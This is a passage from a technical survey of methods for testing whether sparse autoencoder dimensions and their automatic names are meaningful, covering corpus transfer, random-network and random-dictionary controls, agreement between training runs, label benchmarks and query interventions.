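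The autoencoders did have suitable dimensions. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a dimension with over 80% accuracy every time. In one of the two layers they examined, the good dimensions for BoolQ, the equations and the actors were not the ones that the search on SQuAD had selected. A dimension that seems to detect whether a question can be answered may therefore detect only one of several ways in which a question can lack an answer.

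The construction of a dataset can also favour such a narrow dimension. Each unanswerable BoolQ example pairs a question with the passage from a similar example. A dimension could do well by detecting that the two don't quite match, but this would not help it detect an undefined variable. The dimensions that Heindrich and colleagues selected on BoolQ generally transferred worse.

They also reworded the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways. This made little difference, so the dimensions were not tied to one prompt template. But the same dimensions failed on other datasets, so rewording a template is an easier test to pass than changing the corpus.

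For feature names, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment on wording and language. It uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert text from one to the other without changing anything else.

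Karne ran these texts through the language model Gemma 3 27B and recorded which dimensions of its sparse autoencoders were active at the last token. The active dimensions of an English sentence and its English paraphrase had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.63, which means the two share about 77% of their active dimensions if they have the same number. The similarity was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 for unrelated sentences of similar length. Many dimensions therefore respond to something that stays the same when the wording and language change completely.

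Karne selected dimensions that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose names described a subject. On the Serbian versions of the same sentences, these dimensions were inactive up to four times as often as on English paraphrases. Within Serbian, they were inactive up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script. The fourfold gap is an upper bound because the selection favours English and Russian, but this doesn't apply to the gap between scripts, since the selection favours neither Serbian alphabet. A user couldn't tell from a name like "deception" that the dimension works less well in Serbian.

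The studies by Heindrich and Karne concern dimensions inside language models that activate at a single token. Sentence embeddings may behave differently, particularly if the model was trained to place translations close together.

Changing the training corpus changes the dimensions, but this effect is hard to measure because the random starting weights change them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two large autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their starting weights shared just 30% of their features. A comparison between corpora therefore needs a second run on the same corpus, with different starting weights, to show how much the features differ when the corpus doesn't change.

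*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tests how the choice of corpus affects this stability. Cho and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with different starting weights and counted an atom as shared if it had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. For the language model Pythia 2.8B, the two autoencoders shared 29% of their atoms when trained on text generated by Pythia itself, about 22% on two collections of instructions and 13% on a third. Cho and colleagues conclude that atoms are less reproducible when the autoencoders are trained on text unlike the language model's own training data. But for five other models, the model's own text gave no more stable atoms than ordinary web text did, so the effect may appear only when the autoencoders' text is very different from the language model's training data.

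They also propose a simple check for dimensions that don't respond to content. They feed the model random sequences of tokens and call a dimension "fake" if it is active on more than 10% of them. A dimension named "critical reception of music", for example, should not respond to strings of unconnected words. The check finds only dimensions that are active almost indiscriminately, so it would miss one that responds to a single stock phrase.

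Training on a specialised corpus is sometimes the right choice. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that, for a small chat model, an autoencoder trained on chats was better than one trained on other text at representing the model's tendency to refuse requests. Similarly, dimensions that work only on medical text may be enough to explain a medical search engine, as long as that restriction is stated with their names.

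### Testing a name on more than one corpus

These results suggest a way to test a name, although none of the studies above carries out all of it on sentence embeddings. The first step is to remove near-duplicates by keeping one caption per photograph, or at most one or two passages per article for encyclopedia text and research papers. Sentences built from a template also need their names and numbers replaced with placeholders, so that only one of the sentences that become identical is kept. The next step is to compare the top-ranked sentences before and after the removal. If the pattern disappears once each photograph has only one caption, the duplicates produced it.

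The next step is to rank sentences by their value on a dimension, using several corpora that differ in both genre and subject. The values matter as much as the sentences. If the top ten captions have values near 1.0 and the top ten news sentences have values near 0.05, the news list shows only what the dimension does when it is barely active.

One can name a dimension using one corpus and test that name, unchanged, on another, as Bouchacourt and Brison did. The results should also include the score on unseen text from the first corpus, because low scores on both corpora mean the name is bad, while a drop from the first to the second means it doesn't transfer. Some dimensions will not be active on any text in the new corpus, so they can't be scored. Bouchacourt and Brison could score 2,379 dimensions on CURE but between 1,779 and 2,336 on the other corpora. The unscored dimensions have not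 failed the test, but they may well be the most specialised, so averages over the rest could be too favourable.

It also helps to choose some of the test sentences by their meaning alone, to catch gaps like those that Tian and colleagues found.

The last step is to write sentences that separate the shared wording from the supposed meaning. For the caption dimension whose top ten sentences all contain "laying", four kinds of sentence are enough:

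| | Something is lying down | Nothing is lying down |
|---|---|---|
| With "laying" | "a cat laying on a suitcase" | "a man laying bricks in a garden" |
| Without "laying" | "a cat stretched out on a suitcase" | "a man planting roses in a garden" |

Let a and b be the average values of the two kinds in the upper row, and c and d those in the lower row. The effects of the word and of the posture are then

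$$\text{word} = \frac{(a-c)+(b-d)}{2}, \qquad \text{posture} = \frac{(a-b)+(c-d)}{2}$$

If the averages were 0.9 and 0.7 in the upper row and 0.1 and 0 in the lower row, the effect of the word would be 0.75 and the effect of the posture 0.15, so the dimension would mostly follow the word. If only the sentences with both the word and the posture had high values, the two effects would be equal, and neither "laying" nor "lying down" would be a good name by itself. With 50 sentences in each group, the share of sentences that activate the dimension has a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. The four groups should also be similar in length and style, or they will differ in more than the word and the posture.

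Which changes to a sentence make a fair test depends on the dimension's name. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a dimension for a grammatical property should still activate when the words change, but a dimension for a particular word need not. If the name is "the word 'laying'", the sentence about bricks should activate the dimension and the one about the stretched-out cat should not.

Such counterexamples can refute a plausible label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a dimension in a language model's autoencoder that an existing tool had labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label, with verbs such as "runs" or "sings", did not activate the dimension. It responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label had fitted the examples behind it because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

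## Comparing with random codes and untrained models

The word "Hates" could have a dimension of its own even if the language model had learned nothing. A network with random weights still turns each occurrence of a word into a similar vector because its weights are fixed, and an autoencoder can find the direction these vectors share. A label can therefore be correct and hold up against every attempted counterexample without being evidence of anything the network learned.

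A random control replaces one ingredient of the sparse code and keeps the others, so that any drop in the scores can be traced to that ingredient:

| Ingredient | What takes its place | If the scores stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | the same network with random weights | they don't depend on what the network learned |
| Learned dictionary | random atoms, or a random encoder | they don't depend on finding the right directions |
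| Sparsity | a dense code with as many dimensions | something other than sparsity produces them |

Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the real dimensions of BERT's dense embeddings with random directions to test whether the choice of direction mattered. The top-ranked sentences for random directions shared patterns as often as those for the real dimensions. The controls in the two main studies of sparse codes instead replace the network and the dictionary.

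### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the token vectors of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model whose weights they drew at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
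- the same, except that it kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input;
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token embedding, so that a word had a different vector each time it occurred.

The version with fresh noise shows how low the scores can go, since it gives the autoencoder nothing consistent to find.

The autoencoders had 64 times as many dimensions as the model's vectors, with k = 32. Llama 3.1 70B named 100 randomly chosen dimensions of each autoencoder. In the fuzzing test, it then used each name to classify whether the right words were highlighted in a text. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly highlighted text above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

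For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The published examples show how a random model gets good scores. Its dimensions respond to single tokens such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". One is active on "lat" in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Another is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The "Stark" dimension closely resembles the one on which Shin and Kim found Rosetta next to Rosemont.

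Heap and colleagues measured this dependence on single tokens with entropy. If a share p_t of a dimension's total activation falls on token t, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A dimension active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random models, entropy was generally lower, and the dimensions did not become more complex in later layers.

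Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, because the noise version had high entropy throughout and its dimensions had no describable pattern. Entropy is more informative when combined with the naming score. In the random models, the more tokens a dimension responded to, the worse its name predicted its activity. The trained model also had dimensions with both high entropy and high scores, so one description covered many different words. These dimensions are the best evidence of learning in the experiment, but they can't be seen in the average score.

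A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made much the same point about the first version of the study. "Active on this token" is the easiest kind of label to test, so a dictionary full of such dimensions gets a high average score. I find this convincing, but the same problem affects sentence embeddings, where many published examples are names, numbers and phrases.

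An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model and trained an autoencoder on the vectors the shuffled model produced. They found many features that were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", and others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text. They couldn't find sensible interpretations for the features that weren't tied to one token, and concluded that training gives the model's vectors a richer structure than the text alone does.

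The two results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that random networks produce single-token dimensions. Bricken and colleagues noticed what the random networks lacked by reading through the features. An average naming score would not reveal this, because single-token dimensions receive the maximum score. Model size may also matter, since Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in small models.

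Why should a random network preserve anything interpretable? Suppose that the input x is already a sum of a few atoms, x = Dz + ε, where z is sparse and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The atoms have changed from D to WD, but the sparse code z is the same, so an autoencoder that could find z in the input may also find it in the output. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that these may even add sparsity. Sparse autoencoders could encode GloVe word vectors more efficiently after the vectors had passed through an untrained two-layer network.

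This explanation suits language unusually well because its surface units can be both rare and meaningful by themselves, as the word "serendipitous" is. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork does not appear on the board as a single unit. Heap and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

They conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders learn something extra from trained models. They don't rule out that autoencoders do.

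### Random atoms and random encoders

Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders recovered few of the known features in artificial data, also tested real vectors from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In the *frozen decoder* version, the atoms keep their random starting directions and only the encoder learns. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each atom may move, but its cosine with its starting direction must be at least 0.8. In the *frozen encoder* version, the directions that determine when each dimension is active stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the atoms.

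The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each autoencoder has 73,728 dimensions, about 160 of which are active per token. For probing, a program picks the dimension that best separates two groups of texts, such as two professions or two news topics, and trains a simple classifier on it. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best dimension | Probing, best five |
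|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

To measure interpretability, the paper had GPT-4o mini name 200 dimensions of each autoencoder and predict each dimension's activity on 100 texts. The predictions were correct for 90% of texts with the fully trained autoencoder and for 87% or 88% with the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both figures).

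Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and a test of editing the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline does this well on all three. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 in the editing test. The editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was six points behind full training in probing.

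Their significance tests also show a larger gap than "match" suggests. Across models, layers and baselines, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three training runs per version, the remaining comparisons could easily miss a small difference. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

The soft-frozen result looks the most damaging, but a soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a great deal. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r has the form

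$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training is free to choose u, so it can give the atom a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The atom can therefore be some thirty times closer to the feature than chance would put it.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom starting close enough to a given feature to align with it at 0.8 is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. That rules out a close match, but a dimension may not need one to get a good name. They also tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69 but the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64. Even at 0.95, the part of an atom that training can change has a length of 0.31, about fifteen times the typical overlap. So I don't think the soft-frozen version shows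 that dimensions can be interpretable without learned directions.

The free encoder matters even more. A dimension's name describes the texts that activate it, and the encoder determines which texts those are. The encoder still learns as usual when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, so these codes are only partly random, and the naming test does not evaluate the random part.

The frozen encoder is closer to a truly random code, and it did clearly worse. About 30% of its dimensions had naming scores above 0.7, while the fully trained version's scores averaged 0.90. Training evidently affects which dimensions have predictable activity.

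But 30% of 73,728 is about 22,000 dimensions. If a similar share held for a sentence autoencoder with 12,288 dimensions, a random encoder would produce about 3,700 dimensions with passable names, more than enough to fill a table of examples. Korznikov and colleagues point out that choosing the best dimension for a probing task has the same weakness, because almost any concept will correlate with some dimension among tens of thousands.

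There seems to be no published reply to the frozen baselines so far. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their results are consistent with that reading, since most of the usual measures do separate learned dictionaries from partly random ones, but badly.

### Agreement between training runs

An autoencoder's starting weights are also random, so part of any code it learns depends on chance. Retraining it with different starting weights shows how much of the code changes.

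Because the order of the dimensions is arbitrary, the comparison has to ignore it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also by Paulo and Belrose, pairs each dimension in one run with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. It does this once for the atoms and once for the encoder directions. A dimension counts as shared if both pairings match it with the same dimension and both cosines are at least 0.7.

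Two autoencoder runs on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 dimensions and trained on the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their features. The larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B shared 30%, as mentioned earlier. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while more dimensions or a higher k reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more of their features than TopK ones.

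Many unshared dimensions still had good names, so a dimension can pass a naming test and be absent from the next run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name had a detection score of 0.87. The dimension matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and shared dimensions had better names on average.

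In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each dimension in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a matching dimension (one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it). On average, a dimension had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most had one in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

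Stable and unstable dimensions differ in content. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable dimensions and 11% of the stable ones. They mentioned phrases for 4% of the unstable dimensions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a dimension was stable, with 88% accuracy. Unstable dimensions were also active less than half as often as stable ones and contributed little to reconstruction. Setting four times as many unstable dimensions to zero did less damage than setting the stable ones to zero.

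Gerasimov and colleagues don't regard the unstable dimensions as noise, because together they cover much the same region of the space in every run. The toy dictionary can illustrate this. One run might find snow, kitchen and traffic as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might find

$$\left(-\tfrac13,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23,\ -\tfrac13,\ \tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23,\ \tfrac23,\ -\tfrac13\right)$$

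These directions are also perpendicular and cover the same space, but their highest cosine with any of the first three is 0.67, so no feature counts as shared. If snow, kitchens and traffic nearly always occurred together, both sets would give equally sparse codes, and which set a model learned would depend on its starting weights. Retraining from different starting weights would then reproduce the space but not the meanings of its individual dimensions.

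Agreement between dictionaries also needs a random baseline. The average best cosine is above zero even for two random dictionaries, because each atom has thousands of candidates to match. For random dictionaries the size of Shin and Kim's, I calculate an average of about 0.12. This is far below the threshold of 0.7, but the random average is higher in spaces with fewer dimensions.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* makes this comparison for a small network trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, when atoms from different runs agreed no better than random ones. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 passes, to 0.73, or 2.4 times the random level. Stopping training when the reconstruction error levels off may therefore be much too early to get reproducible dimensions.

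*Position* (2025) urges researchers to prioritize agreement between runs and proposes reporting the average correlation between matched features from two runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a guarantee that independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign.

Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't establish what a dimension means, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note. For example, every run may learn a dimension for the same stock phrase. Comparing separately trained networks is a somewhat harder test. Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models with different starting weights by correlating their features' activity on the same text. The median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both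 models were trained on the same data, so a quirk of that data could produce similar features in both.

It is hard to guess how stable the dimensions of sentence embeddings are. They usually come from smaller dictionaries, which favours agreement. But O'Neill and colleagues trained on at most 272,000 texts, whereas the Pythia autoencoders were trained on eight billion tokens.

### Controls for sentence embeddings

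All of these experiments used vectors from inside networks, mostly one vector per token in a language model. None of the studies of sparse sentence embeddings described so far appears to include a random sparse code or an untrained encoder. Such tests may exist elsewhere, but they aren't routine. Four controls would cover the main alternative explanations, and all take little compute compared with training an embedding model.

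#### A random projection cut to the same k

Multiply each embedding by a random matrix R with as many rows as the learned code has dimensions, and keep the k largest values:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(Rx)$$

The random code is exactly as sparse as the learned one, but its directions are untrained. One should subtract the average embedding first, because if all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, the same few dimensions will be active for every sentence.

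The dimensions of a random code look more coherent when the embeddings vary along fewer directions. With 12,288 code dimensions and k = 32, each dimension is active on about 0.26% of sentences. If the sentences are spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions of the embedding space, two sentences that activate the same random dimension will have a cosine only about 0.01 higher than a random pair. If they vary mainly along 50 directions, the difference is about 0.2, which a reader could well notice. Published scores for learned codes are therefore hard to judge without knowing how many directions the embeddings mainly vary along.

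Rarely active dimensions tend to get higher coherence scores, so learned dimensions should be compared with random ones that are active about equally often. Shuffling a dimension's values among the sentences gives another baseline, because it keeps how often the dimension is active but removes any relationship between its values and the sentences.

#### An untrained encoder

To compare with an untrained model, researchers give the network random weights, embed the same sentences, and train a new autoencoder on the embeddings with the same settings. Matching the scale of the random weights to that of the trained weights seems sensible, because in Heap and colleagues' tests, models with scale-matched random weights resembled the trained models more than models from before training did.

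This control could be surprisingly strong. Suppose that an untrained network gives each token w a fixed random vector v_w, whatever the context, and that pooling averages them. If w occurs c_w times among the sentence's n tokens, the embedding is

$$x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w v_w$$

This is a sum of a few atoms, one for each word, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. If the token vectors are roughly perpendicular, a caption of ten different tokens including "laying" has a cosine of 0.32 with the vector for "laying". If "laying" occurs twice and the other eight tokens are all different, the cosine is 0.58.

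An untrained encoder would therefore rank captions that contain "laying" twice above captions that contain it once. Seven of the top ten captions on Trifonov and colleagues' dimension for things lying down contain the word twice. Their network was trained, but this ranking is not evidence that training was necessary. The dimensions for Ajax and the number 21 could have a similar origin. O'Neill and colleagues' "Critique or refutation of theories" would be harder to explain this way, because its top abstracts share no obvious keyword.

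A real untrained network mixes some context into each token, so its results would differ from this calculation. A second version could keep the trained token embeddings and randomise the layers above them. Comparing the two networks would show how much word meanings, such as the similarity of "boat" and "ship", contribute without any understanding of whole sentences.

#### A bag-of-words code

A program can also build a sparse code without a neural network, by giving every word its own dimension and keeping only the k rarest words in each sentence. Every dimension of this code has an accurate name, so the code should score close to the maximum on a detection test, and we shouldn't expect a learned code to beat it on that test.

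The learned code should do better than random codes and untrained models on paraphrases, such as captions about things lying down that don't contain "laying". One can also find the single word whose presence best predicts each learned dimension's activity. If that word predicts nearly all of the activity, the dimension is a word detector and doesn't need a more abstract name.

#### A dense code with equally many dimensions

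A dense code of the same size, trained on the same data without the limit on k, shows how much the extra dimensions contribute by themselves. Nearly all its values are non-zero, so one could count a sentence as active on a dimension when its value is in the top or bottom 0.26%, and score the two ends separately.

Bouchacourt and Brison came closest to this control. Their descriptions predicted activity better for the sparse code than for a dense code of the same size, so sparsity seems to help even when the number of dimensions is held constant, at least for that embedding model and predictor. But the dense code was also learned, so the comparison doesn't show how well a random code with k = 64 would have done.

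## Testing dimensions against known labels and by changing them

Most of the tests so far start from a dimension and look for its meaning. Two other kinds of test don't rely on a reader's impression of ten top-ranked sentences. One is to check whether any dimension varies with a property that people have already labelled. The other is to change a dimension's value and see whether search results change as we would expect from its name. Both can be easier to pass than they look.

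### Differences known in advance

Jiang and colleagues compared collections of texts that differ in a known way. Their document vectors record the highest value each dimension reaches on any token. They compared the film descriptions of one genre with 500 random descriptions from outside that genre. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones and compared the rewrites in each tone with the originals. For each dimension, they calculated the share of texts in each collection on which it was active and subtracted one share from the other.

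GPT-5 then compared the true genre or tone with the names of the five dimensions that had the largest differences. It gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for anything else. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For the casual tone, the top dimension was named "casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". For the organized tone, the top dimension was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts, which scored 0.5. For musicals, it was about developing a creative scenario, which scored 0.

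Nobody had chosen the dimensions or their names with genres in mind, so this is a fair test of both together. But the grading was generous. In one example in GPT-5's instructions, "Korean" and "archaic and poetic diction" count as related. GPT-5 was also instructed to use the closest match when a description has several parts, so four irrelevant names out of five may not have lowered the score. Grading five randomly chosen names in the same way would show how much of the 0.75 comes from this leniency.

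GPT-5 can find differences this large without a sparse code. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the two collections and asked for the main difference in one sentence, it scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

In another test, they used 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. For each property, they kept only the dimensions whose names fitted it and grouped the paragraphs by those dimensions. This recovered each of the four groupings better than dense embeddings, which grouped the paragraphs by topic every time. Because the dimensions were chosen by name, the method would have failed if many of the names had been wrong.

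### A correlation planted in ten texts

A harder test is to hide a pattern in a corpus. Jiang and colleagues added ten texts written by a language model to 990 texts from the Pile, a large and varied collection. The added texts combined properties that seldom go together, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, or the rules of baseball explained in slang. For each pair of dimensions, they then calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information:

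$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

Here p_i is the share of texts on which dimension i is active, and p_ij is the share on which dimensions i and j are both active. The result is 0 if the two dimensions are independent and 1 if they are active on exactly the same texts. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs with a high value but dissimilar names, to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". They found pairs that matched the planted combinations.

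This is a strong test because the experimenter knows the answer before looking at any dimension and can't settle on a theme afterwards. General knowledge doesn't suggest a link between Croatian and emojis either. Both dimensions also have to be selective across the whole corpus. Suppose the Croatian dimension is active on exactly the ten planted texts, and the emoji dimension on those ten and some others. With 40 others, the value is 0.65. With more than 53, it falls below 0.6, a cut-off that Jiang and colleagues used on real corpora. An emoji dimension weakly active on a tenth of all texts would therefore fail, however coherent its top-ranked texts were.

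But other pairs besides the planted ones also have high values. The autoencoder has 61,521 named dimensions, which form about 1.9 billion pairs, and rare dimensions can easily be active on the same texts by chance. If 10,000 dimensions were each active on two random texts, about 100 pairs would share both texts and get a value of 1. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to read many accidental pairs to find the real ones.

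A language model that read the same 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations did worse than the sparse code. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the texts ten times, the model found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others. The order doesn't affect the sparse code's results, because they come from counting.

### Matching dimensions to human labels

A more systematic approach is to take a set of human labels and look for the dimension that fits each one. O'Neill and colleagues suggest using the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, a standard list of concepts, for their astrophysics dimensions, but leave this to future work. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark for images. It uses photographs of birds, labelled with details such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes,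 labelled with the objects in them. The autoencoders work on embeddings from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

The match between a label and a dimension is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of active images that have the label) and recall R (the share of labelled images that are active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 100 photographs show a bird with a striped belly, and a dimension is active on 60 of them and on 20 others, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Unlike most detection tests, this one includes the labelled images on which the dimension is zero. Klotz and colleagues average the best match for each label over all labels and call the result the MATCHScore. Because a property may be split over several dimensions, they also allow groups of up to three dimensions and count a group as active if any of its dimensions is active.

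A dimension can match a label without responding to the property itself. An "umbrella" dimension might respond to wet streets. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image-editing model change one thing in a photograph, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella. Their second measure, the TAPAScore, is

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

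Here Δ_add is the average change in the dimensions matched to the added property, with inactive counted as 0 and active as 1, and Δ_rem is the same average for the removed property. Dimensions that don't respond to the edits score 0.

They then compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations:

| Measure | What it is based on | Did it separate trained from untrained and random? |
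|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | fit with human labels | yes |
| TAPAScore | response to a single edit | yes, most clearly |
| FMS | predicting labels from dimensions | on everyday scenes, but not on birds |
| MS | similarity of the images that activate a dimension | hardly |
| CKNNA | whether neighbouring images stay neighbours | no, the untrained autoencoder scored highest |

The MS result is the most relevant to sentence embeddings because MS is the image counterpart of the coherence score. However, Klotz and colleagues averaged MS over all dimensions, and it was not designed to rate whole autoencoders. The image models themselves were trained in the first two conditions, so even untrained directions were applied to well-organised embeddings.

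A better match to the labels did not always come with a better response to edits. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 dimensions, while the response to edits peaked at far fewer dimensions and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained autoencoder's MATCHScore when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

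The same test should be easier to build for sentences than for images, since writing sentences with and without a word such as "laying" doesn't require an image editor.

### Changing one dimension of a search query

In an intervention, an experimenter changes dimension i of a query's sparse code from z_i to z_i′, and the rebuilt embedding moves along the atom w_i. The dot product between the query and a document d then changes by

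$$(z_i' - z_i)\,(w_i \cdot d)$$

Setting a dimension to zero therefore lowers each document in proportion to its overlap with the atom. In the toy dictionary, the query "a cat lying on a suitcase" is half of the "cat" atom plus one "lying down" atom. Removing "cat" has this effect on six documents, each consisting of a single atom:

| Document | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| something lying down | 1.24 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
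| a kitchen | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| a cat | 0.98 | 0.48 | −0.50 |
| traffic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| water | 0.72 | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| snow | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

The cat document falls most, as it should, but the kitchen document falls nearly as much because the two atoms overlap. Atoms in real dictionaries overlap far less on average, but those for related subjects may overlap a lot. To support a dimension's label, an intervention should therefore change the labelled property of the results and leave other properties mostly unchanged.

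O'Neill and colleagues tested interventions on 50 search queries in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning. For each query, they set one randomly chosen active dimension to zero and raised an inactive one to a value of up to 5. They then gave another language model the top ten papers from before and after the change, and asked it to pick from five names the dimensions that had gone up or down. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

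O'Neill and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the query in words to achieve the same shift. Either method can produce the shift if it changes the query enough, so they compared the two at equal cosine similarity to the original query. At a similarity of 0.75, changing dimensions gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting. Changing whole families of related dimensions worked about as well as changing single ones, but it beat rewriting only when they lowered the values of those dimensions.

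This is the best evidence so far that one can steer a search by changing named dimensions. But the test covers only the dimensions with the best naming scores. With 50 queries, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The test also doesn't show whether the search results changed in other ways. If raising "X-ray reflection spectra" also brought in more review articles, the language model could still pick the right name.

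Shin and Kim give examples but no overall measurement. In addition to the query about heavy machinery, whose first result fell to ninth place, their appendix has three examples with more mixed results than the summaries suggest. For a query about a record jump at the Olympic trials, they removed "Jumping Activities". Most of the sentences about jumpers dropped out of the top five, but one about Mike Powell, the long jump world record holder, rose from fourth to third. For a query about carbon tax credits, they removed "Climate Change Awareness", and a sentence about an environmental tax in Sweden entered the top five.

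In all three examples, the similarity scores of the top five results also went up, for example from 0.848 to 0.855 for the first result about jumping. One would not expect removing part of a query to bring it closer to its best matches. The scores may have risen because Shin and Kim seem to compare the original embedding with one that has been both rebuilt and changed. Rebuilding alone loses about 7% of the variance, probably including much of what is peculiar to the query, and this loss could move the embedding closer to those of sentences in general.

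### What an intervention has to be compared with

Setting a dimension to zero is practically guaranteed to have some effect that matches its name. Shin and Kim's encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so a dimension's top-ranked sentences, which supplied its name, are broadly those with the largest dot product with its atom. Setting the dimension to zero subtracts a multiple of that atom from the query, which lowers the scores of the same kind of sentence most. Subtracting a random direction would also have an effect that matches its name if someone named it after its own top-ranked sentences, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that such sentences usually share a pattern.

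An intervention therefore needs several comparisons. The simplest is to rebuild the query without changing any dimension, which shows the effect of the reconstruction error. One can also avoid this error altogether by adding the change to the original embedding:

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,w_i$$

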